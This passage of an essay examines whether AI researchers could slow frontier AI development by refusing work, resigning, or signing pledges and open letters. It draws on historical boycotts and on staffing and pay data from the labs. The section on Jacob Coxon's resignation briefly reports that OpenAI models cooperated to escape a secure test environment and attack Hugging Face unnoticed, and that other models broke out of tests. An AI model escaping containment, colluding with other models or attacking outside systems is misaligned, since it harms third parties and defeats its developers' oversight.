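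The students who campaigned against Palantir in 2019 were deliberately following the example of the campaign against Dow's recruiters, according to OnLabor, a blog about workers and unions. Palantir sells software for analysing large amounts of data, and one of its customers was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that finds and deports immigrants. #NoTechForICE, the campaign that coordinated the students, said Palantir had two contracts with the agency worth millions of dollars.

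In September 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 universities, including Stanford, Harvard and Yale, pledged not to work at Palantir "while it continues to do business with ICE" (The Hill's *Over 1,000 students across 17 colleges pledge not to work at Palantir*). Like the French students' later pledge about BNP Paribas, it took effect immediately and would end if the company met the demand. By the campaign's own count, more than 3,000 students at over 35 campuses eventually signed, an average of fewer than 90 per campus (#NoTechForICE's *Students vs ICE*). There seems to be no record of how many studied computer science or would have considered working at Palantir.

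The campaigners thought that technology companies depend on a steady supply of graduates, so Palantir's growth would be in danger if enough universities turned against it. Palantir had given elite universities tens of thousands of dollars in return for access to students through careers fairs, information sessions and CVs, according to the pledge letter quoted in Vice's *College Kids Are Vowing Not to Work for Palantir*. Students also targeted this access, handing out leaflets at a Harvard careers fair and projecting their slogan onto a building at Berkeley, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019).

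At Duke, Cat Jeon stood beside Palantir's recruiting table and asked students whether they knew that the company worked with ICE. She told Euronews that some left the queue. These students are more interesting than most of the people who signed the pledge, because they had been willing to talk to the company until someone told them about the contract. But there were few of them, the account comes from the activist herself, and they might have applied online later.

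Palantir did not give in. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had written in the Washington Post that month that it would continue its ICE contracts, according to Business Insider's *Over 1,200 students at 17 universities including Stanford*. In December the company said it did not work for the branch of ICE that enforced the separation of migrant children from their parents, according to Pressman (2019), in *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations*. Palantir apparently cared about its reputation, but not enough to end its ICE contracts.

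The students' prediction about Palantir's growth was wrong. The company listed its shares in New York in September 2020, became one of the most valuable software companies in America, and took on more work for ICE in 2025. The pledge may still have hurt its reputation and forced it to pay engineers more, but not by enough to hold the company back. The best test of the pledge's effect would be whether students at the 35 campuses became less likely than similar students elsewhere to apply to Palantir or accept its offers.

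Signers who avoided Palantir could also end up doing related work, because the pledge did not stop them from joining Amazon. #NoTechForICE accused Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce of doing business with the immigration authorities too, and the Harvard students wanted Amazon to stop hosting Palantir's software.

### Why KAIST gave way

A narrow demand helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Dow and Palantir both refused narrow demands. Dow's critics wanted it to drop one of its more than 800 products, and Palantir's wanted it to drop one customer.

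To satisfy their critics, Dow, Palantir and SDI's managers would have had to let down a government, but KAIST did not. Dow's managers thought it unthinkable to deny soldiers a weapon, and Palantir might have worried that other agencies would stop trusting a supplier that walked away from ICE. SDI's managers were in an even worse position, since the physicists wanted Congress to stop supporting the whole programme. KAIST could satisfy its critics and keep both the centre and its partner. It also didn't have to admit a mistake, because it said it had never intended to build the weapons.

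KAIST also had more reason than Dow or Palantir to care about the people refusing. A university's reputation depends largely on what other researchers think of it, and if Stuart Russell publicly refuses to visit, inviting somebody less famous does not repair the damage. The letter came while the United Nations was discussing how to control autonomous weapons, so the press was likely to notice. The 50 or so signers could harm KAIST's reputation even if few of them had ever planned to work with it.

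This may be why so few people were enough. The AI researchers only had to be people whose good opinion KAIST wanted, while the physicists needed thousands of signatures to persuade Congress that their profession opposed SDI. The AI researchers also gave up very little. A professor in Sydney or Berkeley who promises not to visit a Korean university sacrifices much less than a physicist who turns down a grant or an engineer who resigns from a frontier AI lab.

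KAIST's quick concession is therefore weak evidence of how much pressure the researchers could have applied. To avoid a longer dispute, KAIST gave up something it said it did not want. If the researchers had demanded that it close the centre or break with Hanwha, it would have had to decide whether keeping their collaboration was worth that loss.

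## How much AI labs depend on a small pool of researchers

A researcher who refuses to work for a frontier AI lab can give up millions of dollars a year, far more than the signers of the KAIST boycott gave up. The refusal hurts the lab more if few other people could do the job.

### Staff, pay and turnover

Frontier AI labs have hired quickly. Anthropic added more than 4,000 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or about 200 a month.

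| Date | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | | About 940 |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | |
| September 2026 | | About 5,300 |

The 2023 figures come from The Information, OpenAI's 2026 figure from Fortune (2026), and the last two for Anthropic from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 staff by the end of 2026. These totals include sales and product staff, so the number of researchers is harder to establish. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about its own use of AI, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

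OpenAI's British subsidiary spent an average of £2.3 million on each of its 110 employees in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That is about 70 times a British graduate's typical starting salary. By mid-2025, some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The company reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to stop people joining a start-up run by its former chief scientist. Later that year, offers to the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Some of the largest reported sums are disputed.

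Nolan also cites retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Of the people each company had hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. These ratios don't show how many people moved. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in the year to August 2026. That is roughly 1% of OpenAI's staff in March 2026.

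Several of the field's best-known researchers changed employers in 2026. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes with AI, to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Google had paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with Shazeer's start-up that brought him back to the company, and he stayed for less than two years.

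### The few who can lead training

Labs compete hardest for people who know how to train a large model from start to finish. These people have to decide the model's size, the mixture of data and the order of the training steps, and they learn this mostly from expensive failures. A recruiter quoted in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, said about 200 people in China could lead large-scale training. Recruiters have an interest in making talent sound scarce, but a personnel manager at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, told the site that the company's own list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had only a few hundred names.

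The pool is small partly because few companies can train new researchers. One complete experiment on a very large model can cost millions of dollars in computing power, so people can learn the job only at an organization that will cover the cost of their mistakes. Universities therefore can't produce more of these researchers by admitting more students, as they could with petroleum engineers.

Labs can recruit other engineers from a much larger pool, because thousands of people at Apple, Google and Amazon have the skills to build an app or keep servers running. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

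Even the most senior people are replaceable if they leave one at a time. Nine of OpenAI's 11 founders have left, by 钟's count, and the company is still a leader in the field. The founders left over several years, which gave their colleagues time to learn their work. If most of the staff left at once, nobody would be there to take over.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

This nearly happened at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed.

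Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Late on Sunday the board instead hired Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Hours later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board. They said they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They said they would do so imminently unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. By that evening more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match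 the employees' pay. Late on Tuesday, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The letter worked much like a conditional pledge. Nobody had to resign first and hope that others would follow, and every signer could see how many colleagues had signed. The company could not have replaced them all, since no company can hire 700 AI specialists in a week. The directors gave way within two days, even though, according to the letter, they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

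But the staff risked very little. Microsoft offered them the same work, with the same boss and the same pay. Many also stood to gain from Altman's return, because the crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Business Insider later reported that many had not wanted to work for Microsoft, so some may have been bluffing.

The staff also wanted OpenAI to carry on as before, as did Altman, Microsoft and the other investors, so the directors had almost no allies. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes (Lazzaro 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Two of the new directors replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". If Toner is right, the staff used their leverage to defeat an attempt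 at oversight. The investors would have opposed the staff, and Microsoft would have had no reason to offer them all jobs, if they had threatened to leave unless OpenAI stopped training more powerful models.

Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a dispute of this kind. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, creates a special class of shares for employees, with votes on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. But this gives employees little power over the founders.

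Researchers have won some smaller changes since 2023 without threatening a mass departure. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also told her they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. Researchers plausibly had some influence, because OpenAI would struggle to replace them, but OpenAI was also facing a political backlash and says its policy depends on what it sees in its own technology, so their effect is difficult to isolate. There are also limits to their influence. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, and Curi took this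 as a signal about how much dissent it would tolerate.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

A technology company can have trouble recruiting even when nobody organises a boycott, as happened at Facebook. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A year later, former Facebook recruiters told CNBC that far fewer candidates were accepting the company's offers. Among graduates of leading universities, the acceptance rate had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. Among software engineers, it had fallen from nearly 90% in late 2016 to almost 50% in early 2019.

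Facebook called the figures "totally wrong". Even if they were right, the company could have made up for the fall by making more offers. Hiring 100 graduates takes about 118 offers at an acceptance rate of 85%, and about 222 at 45%. Making the extra offers would be expensive and might mean accepting weaker candidates, but a company with plenty of applicants could do it. Facebook's workforce grew by 36% in the year to March 2019, and from about 25,000 at the end of 2017 to about 72,000 at the end of 2021.

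The fall in acceptances may have had other causes, since rival technology companies also offered high pay. Facebook changed its privacy practices, but under heavy pressure from regulators, who fined it $5 billion in 2019.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had the lowest retention rate of the four in SignalFire's figures. Axios reports that Meta has spent heavily on leading AI researchers, but several of them left soon afterwards. A poor reputation might partly explain this, but researchers also choose a lab for its computing power and the freedom to pursue their own ideas.

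### Leaving one lab for another

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he had joined Anthropic to do almost the same job, so the field kept his expertise even though OpenAI lost it.

A move like this can still put pressure on the old employer. Axios notes that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, and a lab may have to match rivals' offers to keep them. If researchers prefer the safer lab, every lab has a reason to become safer. Leike's move was part of a wider pattern of people leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, which had a better reputation for safety. But Anthropic was also growing fast and had popular coding models, so the 8:1 ratio does not measure researchers' concern about safety.

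Moves between labs may be counterproductive for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, because researchers take their knowledge of how to train models with them. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's work on models that handle images as well as text. According to a Chinese article, his arrival led to rapid progress on such models at ByteDance. Anthropic was founded by a group that left OpenAI over safety concerns, and it is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

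Google DeepMind reportedly makes some departing researchers wait six to 12 months before joining a rival, and pays their normal salary in the meantime. This is one of the few arrangements that takes researchers out of the field for a while. The company evidently thinks keeping their skills from competitors is worth up to a year's pay.

### Computing power

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost three times the $3.2 billion it spent on staff. Some of that computing power serves customers, so these figures don't show how the research budget is split between staff and computing. But if researchers are already waiting for chips, a lab that loses a tenth of its researchers will slow down by less than a tenth, because each remaining researcher can run more experiments.

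In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to the company's own data, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. If researchers refused to work on one especially dangerous model, their lab would probably reassign the chips in the same way.

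Chips could also make a mass walkout more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills that large can't afford to leave its chips idle for lack of people to direct the work, so it has a strong reason to keep its researchers happy. Paying them more may be the cheapest way to do that. If Anthropic had paid all its staff 8% more, the size of the Swedish wage gap, it would have spent about $250 million more over those six months, or 1.5% of its revenue.

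### AI systems that do the research

Labs also need fewer people for some of the work. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing 80% of the company's production code by June 2026. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. According to The Decoder, the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff, whose median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model had multiplied their output by four. The company thought even that was slightly high.

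OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output. OpenAI also said it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

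OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and they use AI agents very little for high-level planning. Even when an agent succeeded at a task that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of cases.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each spend four days a week writing code and one day deciding what to try next. If AI agents take over all the coding, 20 people working full time can make the same number of decisions. The lab might still prefer to keep all 100 and run five times as many experiments, but if it has only enough chips for twice as many, it needs only 40 people. A walkout by half the staff would have halved the lab's research before automation, but now the remaining 50 could still run as many experiments as its chips allow.

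The example assumes that any researcher can make the decisions. If only ten of them are good at it, those ten become more valuable, because each now directs far more work. OpenAI expects something like this, with the tasks that are hardest to automate becoming the main bottlenecks. Automation therefore weakens the position of most engineers first, and for a time it may strengthen the position of the few who choose the lab's direction.

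Axios reports that some AI researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of their work, and think their expertise will command a premium for only a short time longer. That could be a reason to use their leverage while they have it, but it also gives them a reason to earn as much as possible now, which makes refusing a job harder.

### One lab or all of them

In the earlier example, a pledge left posts empty only at the employer that needed nearly all of the 1,000 graduates. AI labs as a group may be in that position, but a single lab is not, even when it is hiring people to lead training, because it can recruit from its rivals.

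Suppose 500 people in the world can lead training and five labs employ 90 each, or 450 in total. If 100 of the 500 refuse to work for one lab, that lab can still fill its 90 posts from the other 400, though it may have to pay more. The people who refuse can take the jobs its new recruits left. If the same 100 refuse to work for any of the five labs, only 400 people remain for 450 posts, and 50 posts stay empty however much the labs pay.

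Boycotting a single lab is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the field, since signers can keep their careers and most of their income. A boycott could still persuade that lab to change if its leaders feared falling behind. To slow the whole field, researchers would have to leave it and give up higher pay than oil companies have offered graduates.

The labs would also have time to adapt. They could promote deputies, who have watched the training leaders at work, or redesign the work to need fewer leaders. If automation halved the number of posts to 225, more than 275 of the 500 would have to refuse before any post stayed empty. Knowing how long a capable deputy needs to take over a large training project would help show how long a joint refusal would have to last, but nobody seems to have measured this.

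By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. If OpenAI comes close to its target, it will need few of the new undergraduates who pledge not to work there, and the people with the most leverage will be those who already work at the labs or are about to join them.

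## Calls on researchers to refuse or leave AI labs

Most calls to refuse work at AI labs have come from people in or near the field, and students have played little part. Nobody seems to have organised a student campaign against the labs' recruiters in 2025 or 2026, though students have protested about AI in other ways. Boston-area students planned a walkout for 20 October 2026 to demand a national freeze on AI development (Boston 25 News, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026). Students at San Diego State University called on the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI (Hyson, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, 2026), but cancelling it would not bar the company from careers fairs.

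### A careers charity and its job board

The closest match to a campaign for a recruitment ban is a dispute about 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want to do good with their careers. Like a university careers service, it runs a job board. The board includes some jobs at frontier AI labs because the charity thinks the right people could reduce the risk of a catastrophe by working there.

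In July 2024 Raemon, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers of the charity 80,000 Hours meet, asked the charity to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) argued that the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI systems and had not come close to providing it. OpenAI had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan might do good there, but thought a public job board would mostly send people who didn't understand the company's problems. Raemon wanted OpenAI to have a way to regain good standing, but could think of few convincing steps, the main one being the departure of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

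The board's manager, Conor Barnes, agreed in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that OpenAI had behaved badly but kept it on the board. He said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. About a month earlier, after news stories about OpenAI, the charity had cut its listings there to information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

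Several people replied that readers would take a listing as an endorsement despite any disclaimer. One pointed out that anybody able to do important safety work at OpenAI had already heard of the company, so the listing would most affect people who were hesitating and might take it as a sign that the job was a good one. Campaigners against oil recruiters also rely on influencing undecided people. Another commenter, who organised groups for people interested in AI safety, considered telling them not to trust the charity's advice until it added warnings.

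In early July the charity said that it "recommended" certain positions at OpenAI. About a month later it said only that it "posted" them, with a note about concerns over how the company treated its staff. Barnes gave the forum discussion some of the credit for the change. The charity moved further over the year. In February 2024 one of his colleagues was still defending the listing of some jobs outside safety, but Barnes later described the policy as "to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies", meaning jobs that make AI models more powerful.

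80,000 Hours has since made its warnings much harsher. In March 2026 it listed 30 safety, policy and security jobs at OpenAI on a page that also said it did "not recommend almost any roles" there. By late November its page on Anthropic, which listed 38 such jobs, described the race between frontier companies as "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety job at one of these companies only if they had a confident case for the job's impact and had checked that case with other people.

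This amounts to a recruitment ban on one kind of work. The labs probably lose few capability researchers because of it, since they advertise everywhere and the charity's readers are already unusually worried about AI. A complete ban would have reached similar readers, so OpenAI would mainly have lost applicants for safety jobs. Raemon thought many of those jobs did little for safety, so the dispute was about whether they were worth filling.

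The charity's influence over this audience may be growing. In July 2026 its job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). About 88% of the board's users had been clicking only or mostly on jobs related to advanced AI. The charity also has close ties to the field. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024) discloses that a co-founder of the charity's largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. This is relevant to readers deciding whether to join Anthropic, though it doesn't make the guide's advice wrong.

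### Refusing part of the work

Researchers can also work at a lab but refuse certain tasks. In an online discussion, one OpenAI researcher described a personal pledge that would have ruled out directly trying to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. It would also have ruled out work on making models helpful and harmless assistants, and on the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The researcher had never done any of this at OpenAI, despite many opportunities. The closest they had come was studying how RLHF goes wrong when a model learns to score well on an imperfect measure of what people want.

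Many people at the labs would describe all of the tasks the researcher ruled out as safety work, so the researcher's position was stricter than that of 80,000 Hours. The researcher presumably ruled them out because a model that behaves well is also a better product.

A limit like this is a much smaller sacrifice for the researcher than resigning, but it puts little pressure on the lab, which can give the task to a colleague. Nobody outside the lab would know that anyone had refused. A lab can also easily erode the limit. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks to try out for other roles instead. A researcher who wants to keep to a limit would do well to agree it with a manager before joining.

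### Resigning with a warning

People who resign in protest withdraw all their labour, and most of those who attract attention also publicly explain why. Jan Leike, who complained about OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in 2024, was an early example. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*.

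Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can build its own successors. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026).

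Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff receive them after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that it would under pressure. He was predicting what the company would do, based on what he knew of the AI race, rather than exposing misconduct.

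Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Earlier warnings had spread much less, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) asked what was different. The shares he lost can't explain the first wave of interest, because he disclosed the loss only after the posts had spread. The timing probably helped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), several OpenAI models had worked together that summer to escape a secure test environment and attack the AI company Hugging Face without their developers noticing, and models at Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of tests.

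Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted stricter rules, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

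No wave of resignations seems to have followed, and neither company is known to have changed its plans because of Coxon. Anthropic was growing fast and could easily do without one researcher who had been there for four months, so any effect he had came from what he said. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which wasn't strictly a call to quit. They could call for different conditions while keeping their jobs, as Hubinger and Marks did. But the press might have paid little attention to any of the three if Coxon had stayed.

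Leaving can also free someone for other work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's head of governance, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Both would probably have had less public influence if they had stayed at the company.

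### A pledge that waits for others

A researcher who resigns alone gives up a job and barely slows the lab. A conditional pledge, which binds only once enough others have signed, is meant to solve this problem. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in 2026, sets out how such a pledge might work.

Each signer would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier AI lab signed. The proposal does not specify K or N. The seven labs it covers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. When the pledge took effect, signers could keep it without resigning, by taking holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company rules, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

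The organisers would first survey lab employees on whether any version of the pledge would appeal to them and what might keep them from signing. If enough were interested, the organisers would build a secure website. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would publish the names only once every lab had reached N. Until then, the site would show a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so that signers could see how close the labs were to N and plan ahead.

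The proposal includes no good way to check that a signer works at a lab without some risk that the employer will find out. The obvious method, using a work email address, is not safe. The promise of secrecy is therefore the weakest part of the design. A signer whose name leaked early could lose her job without having slowed anything down.

The threshold also gives the least willing lab a veto, because every lab must reach N signatures. If N were 100 and 1,000 people signed at each of six labs but only 99 at the seventh, nobody would have to stop. The least willing lab would probably be a Chinese one, because Chinese researchers could face worse than dismissal for joining. The author asked readers whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile, but some Western researchers might refuse to sign that version for fear of helping China.

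A fixed number of signers is also a poor measure of how much work would stop. At OpenAI and Anthropic, 100 people would be about 2% of the staff. Losing 100 product managers would barely affect the labs' work, but losing 100 people who knew how to run large training projects could stop much of the research. A threshold based on the share of researchers in certain teams would be a better measure, though it would make the signers easier to identify.

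The proposal lists other reasons people might not sign. Some couldn't go without pay for several months. Foreign staff on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit, have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, Microsoft had promised them jobs. Nobody has made these signers a similar offer.

One reader also objected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The same reader estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would fail unless staff at xAI and similar companies joined in. The author accepted that the gap was small and that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect, but said most people still thought a walkout would slow the labs down.

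The author hoped the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high count would show that many researchers were ready to make a sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. The author thought a low count would show that the industry can't regulate itself, but a government could just as easily conclude that the people who know the technology best are not very worried. Organisers would be wise to hide the counts until they were respectably large. The author could not lead the project, and nobody seems to have launched it.

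Others have suggested a strike or a trade union. The post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges lab employees to resign by email the same day. In the comments, its author also suggested a strike to demand that labs drop capability research in favour of alignment. A reader replied that strikers would lose their jobs, though a strike might work in a year or two. A union would give staff some experience of acting together, but its members might care more about pay than about catastrophe.

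### Statements that withhold no labour

Lab employees have been much more willing to sign statements that don't commit them to stop work. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of its models, and was also in talks with Google and OpenAI. Staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

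The letter soon had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The signers made up roughly 1% of OpenAI's staff and a far smaller share of Google's. About half stayed anonymous, but the organisers, who said they belonged to no AI company, had verified that every signer worked at Google or OpenAI. This is encouraging for a conditional pledge because it shows that hundreds of employees will trust outsiders with their names, though they might be more careful if they were promising to walk out.

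The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Like the boycotters of KAIST, they wanted a narrow promise that a company could make without giving up all military work.

In a memo to staff that Friday, a day after the letter passed 200 signatures, Altman said OpenAI would set the same limits as Anthropic. The signers got the statement they wanted from one of the two companies. But Anthropic's public stand was also putting pressure on Altman, and he may have decided before he saw the letter. The memo was also easier to revise than a contract would be.

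"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, attracted more signers and more senior ones. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 lab employees had signed. The number had passed 1,300 by September. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

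The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. This helps to explain why so many could sign. A statement that a chief executive is happy to sign puts little pressure on him, and by signing it he asks the government to solve a problem that his own company is helping to create. The signers could answer that no lab can safely slow down alone, and that rivals will trust one another only if somebody neutral can check on them.

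Nolan links the growing staff concern that had produced the statement to OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to pause some training that summer. But the companies were also investigating why their models had broken into other people's systems, which would have been a good reason to pause even without the staff's concern. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. By October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined other public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

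### Arguments for refusing

People who want researchers to refuse to work at AI labs usually reason that few people can do the work, so each refusal should slow it down. 80,000 Hours argues that high salaries and fast hiring show that labs are short of talent. It adds that a lab's first choice for a job will probably do it better than the second choice would, which is bad if the work is harmful.

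When a researcher refuses a job, the lab can hire its second choice, so it loses only the difference between the two. If the first choice would get 10% more done, the lab loses a tenth of one person's work. It may hire the second choice from a rival, which then has to find a replacement, and so on until a company hires someone from outside the field. The field as a whole therefore loses roughly the difference between the researcher who refused and that last recruit, plus whatever work the moves disrupt. That is very little for most engineers, but it could be a lot for the few hundred people who can lead a large training run, because there may be nobody suitable outside the field. However, automated research may soon let labs manage with fewer people.

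Refusal can also change what the public believes. The person who wrote the conditional pledge suspects that outsiders conclude the danger can't be serious because researchers keep working. Sceptics also dismiss the labs' own warnings as advertising for powerful products, but the same warning is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who gave up a salary and shares to issue it.

Resignations may have less effect the more often they happen, and Nolan already describes dramatic ones as not uncommon. A researcher who resigns also loses access to new information, so her warnings go out of date within months. These are good reasons to time a resignation carefully or to leave as a group. But resignations can still have an effect, since Coxon's posts reached a huge audience even after years of earlier warnings.

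Another argument for refusing rests on personal responsibility. It does not depend on the boycott working, so it applies even if labs replace the people who refuse or automate their work. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense case for not doing a job you believe is harmful, even if somebody else will do it. Many of the honest participants in the Zurich experiments behaved as if they agreed.

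Its opponents can reply that people are also responsible for harm they could have prevented. On this view, a careful researcher who could make a dangerous system safer, but leaves to avoid being involved in harm, has put her own conscience first. This argument works only if she really can make the system safer. Barnes said his charity would never list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do it less harmfully than someone else, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It seems reasonable for a researcher to be almost as wary of using that reasoning to justify her own job.

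### Arguments for staying

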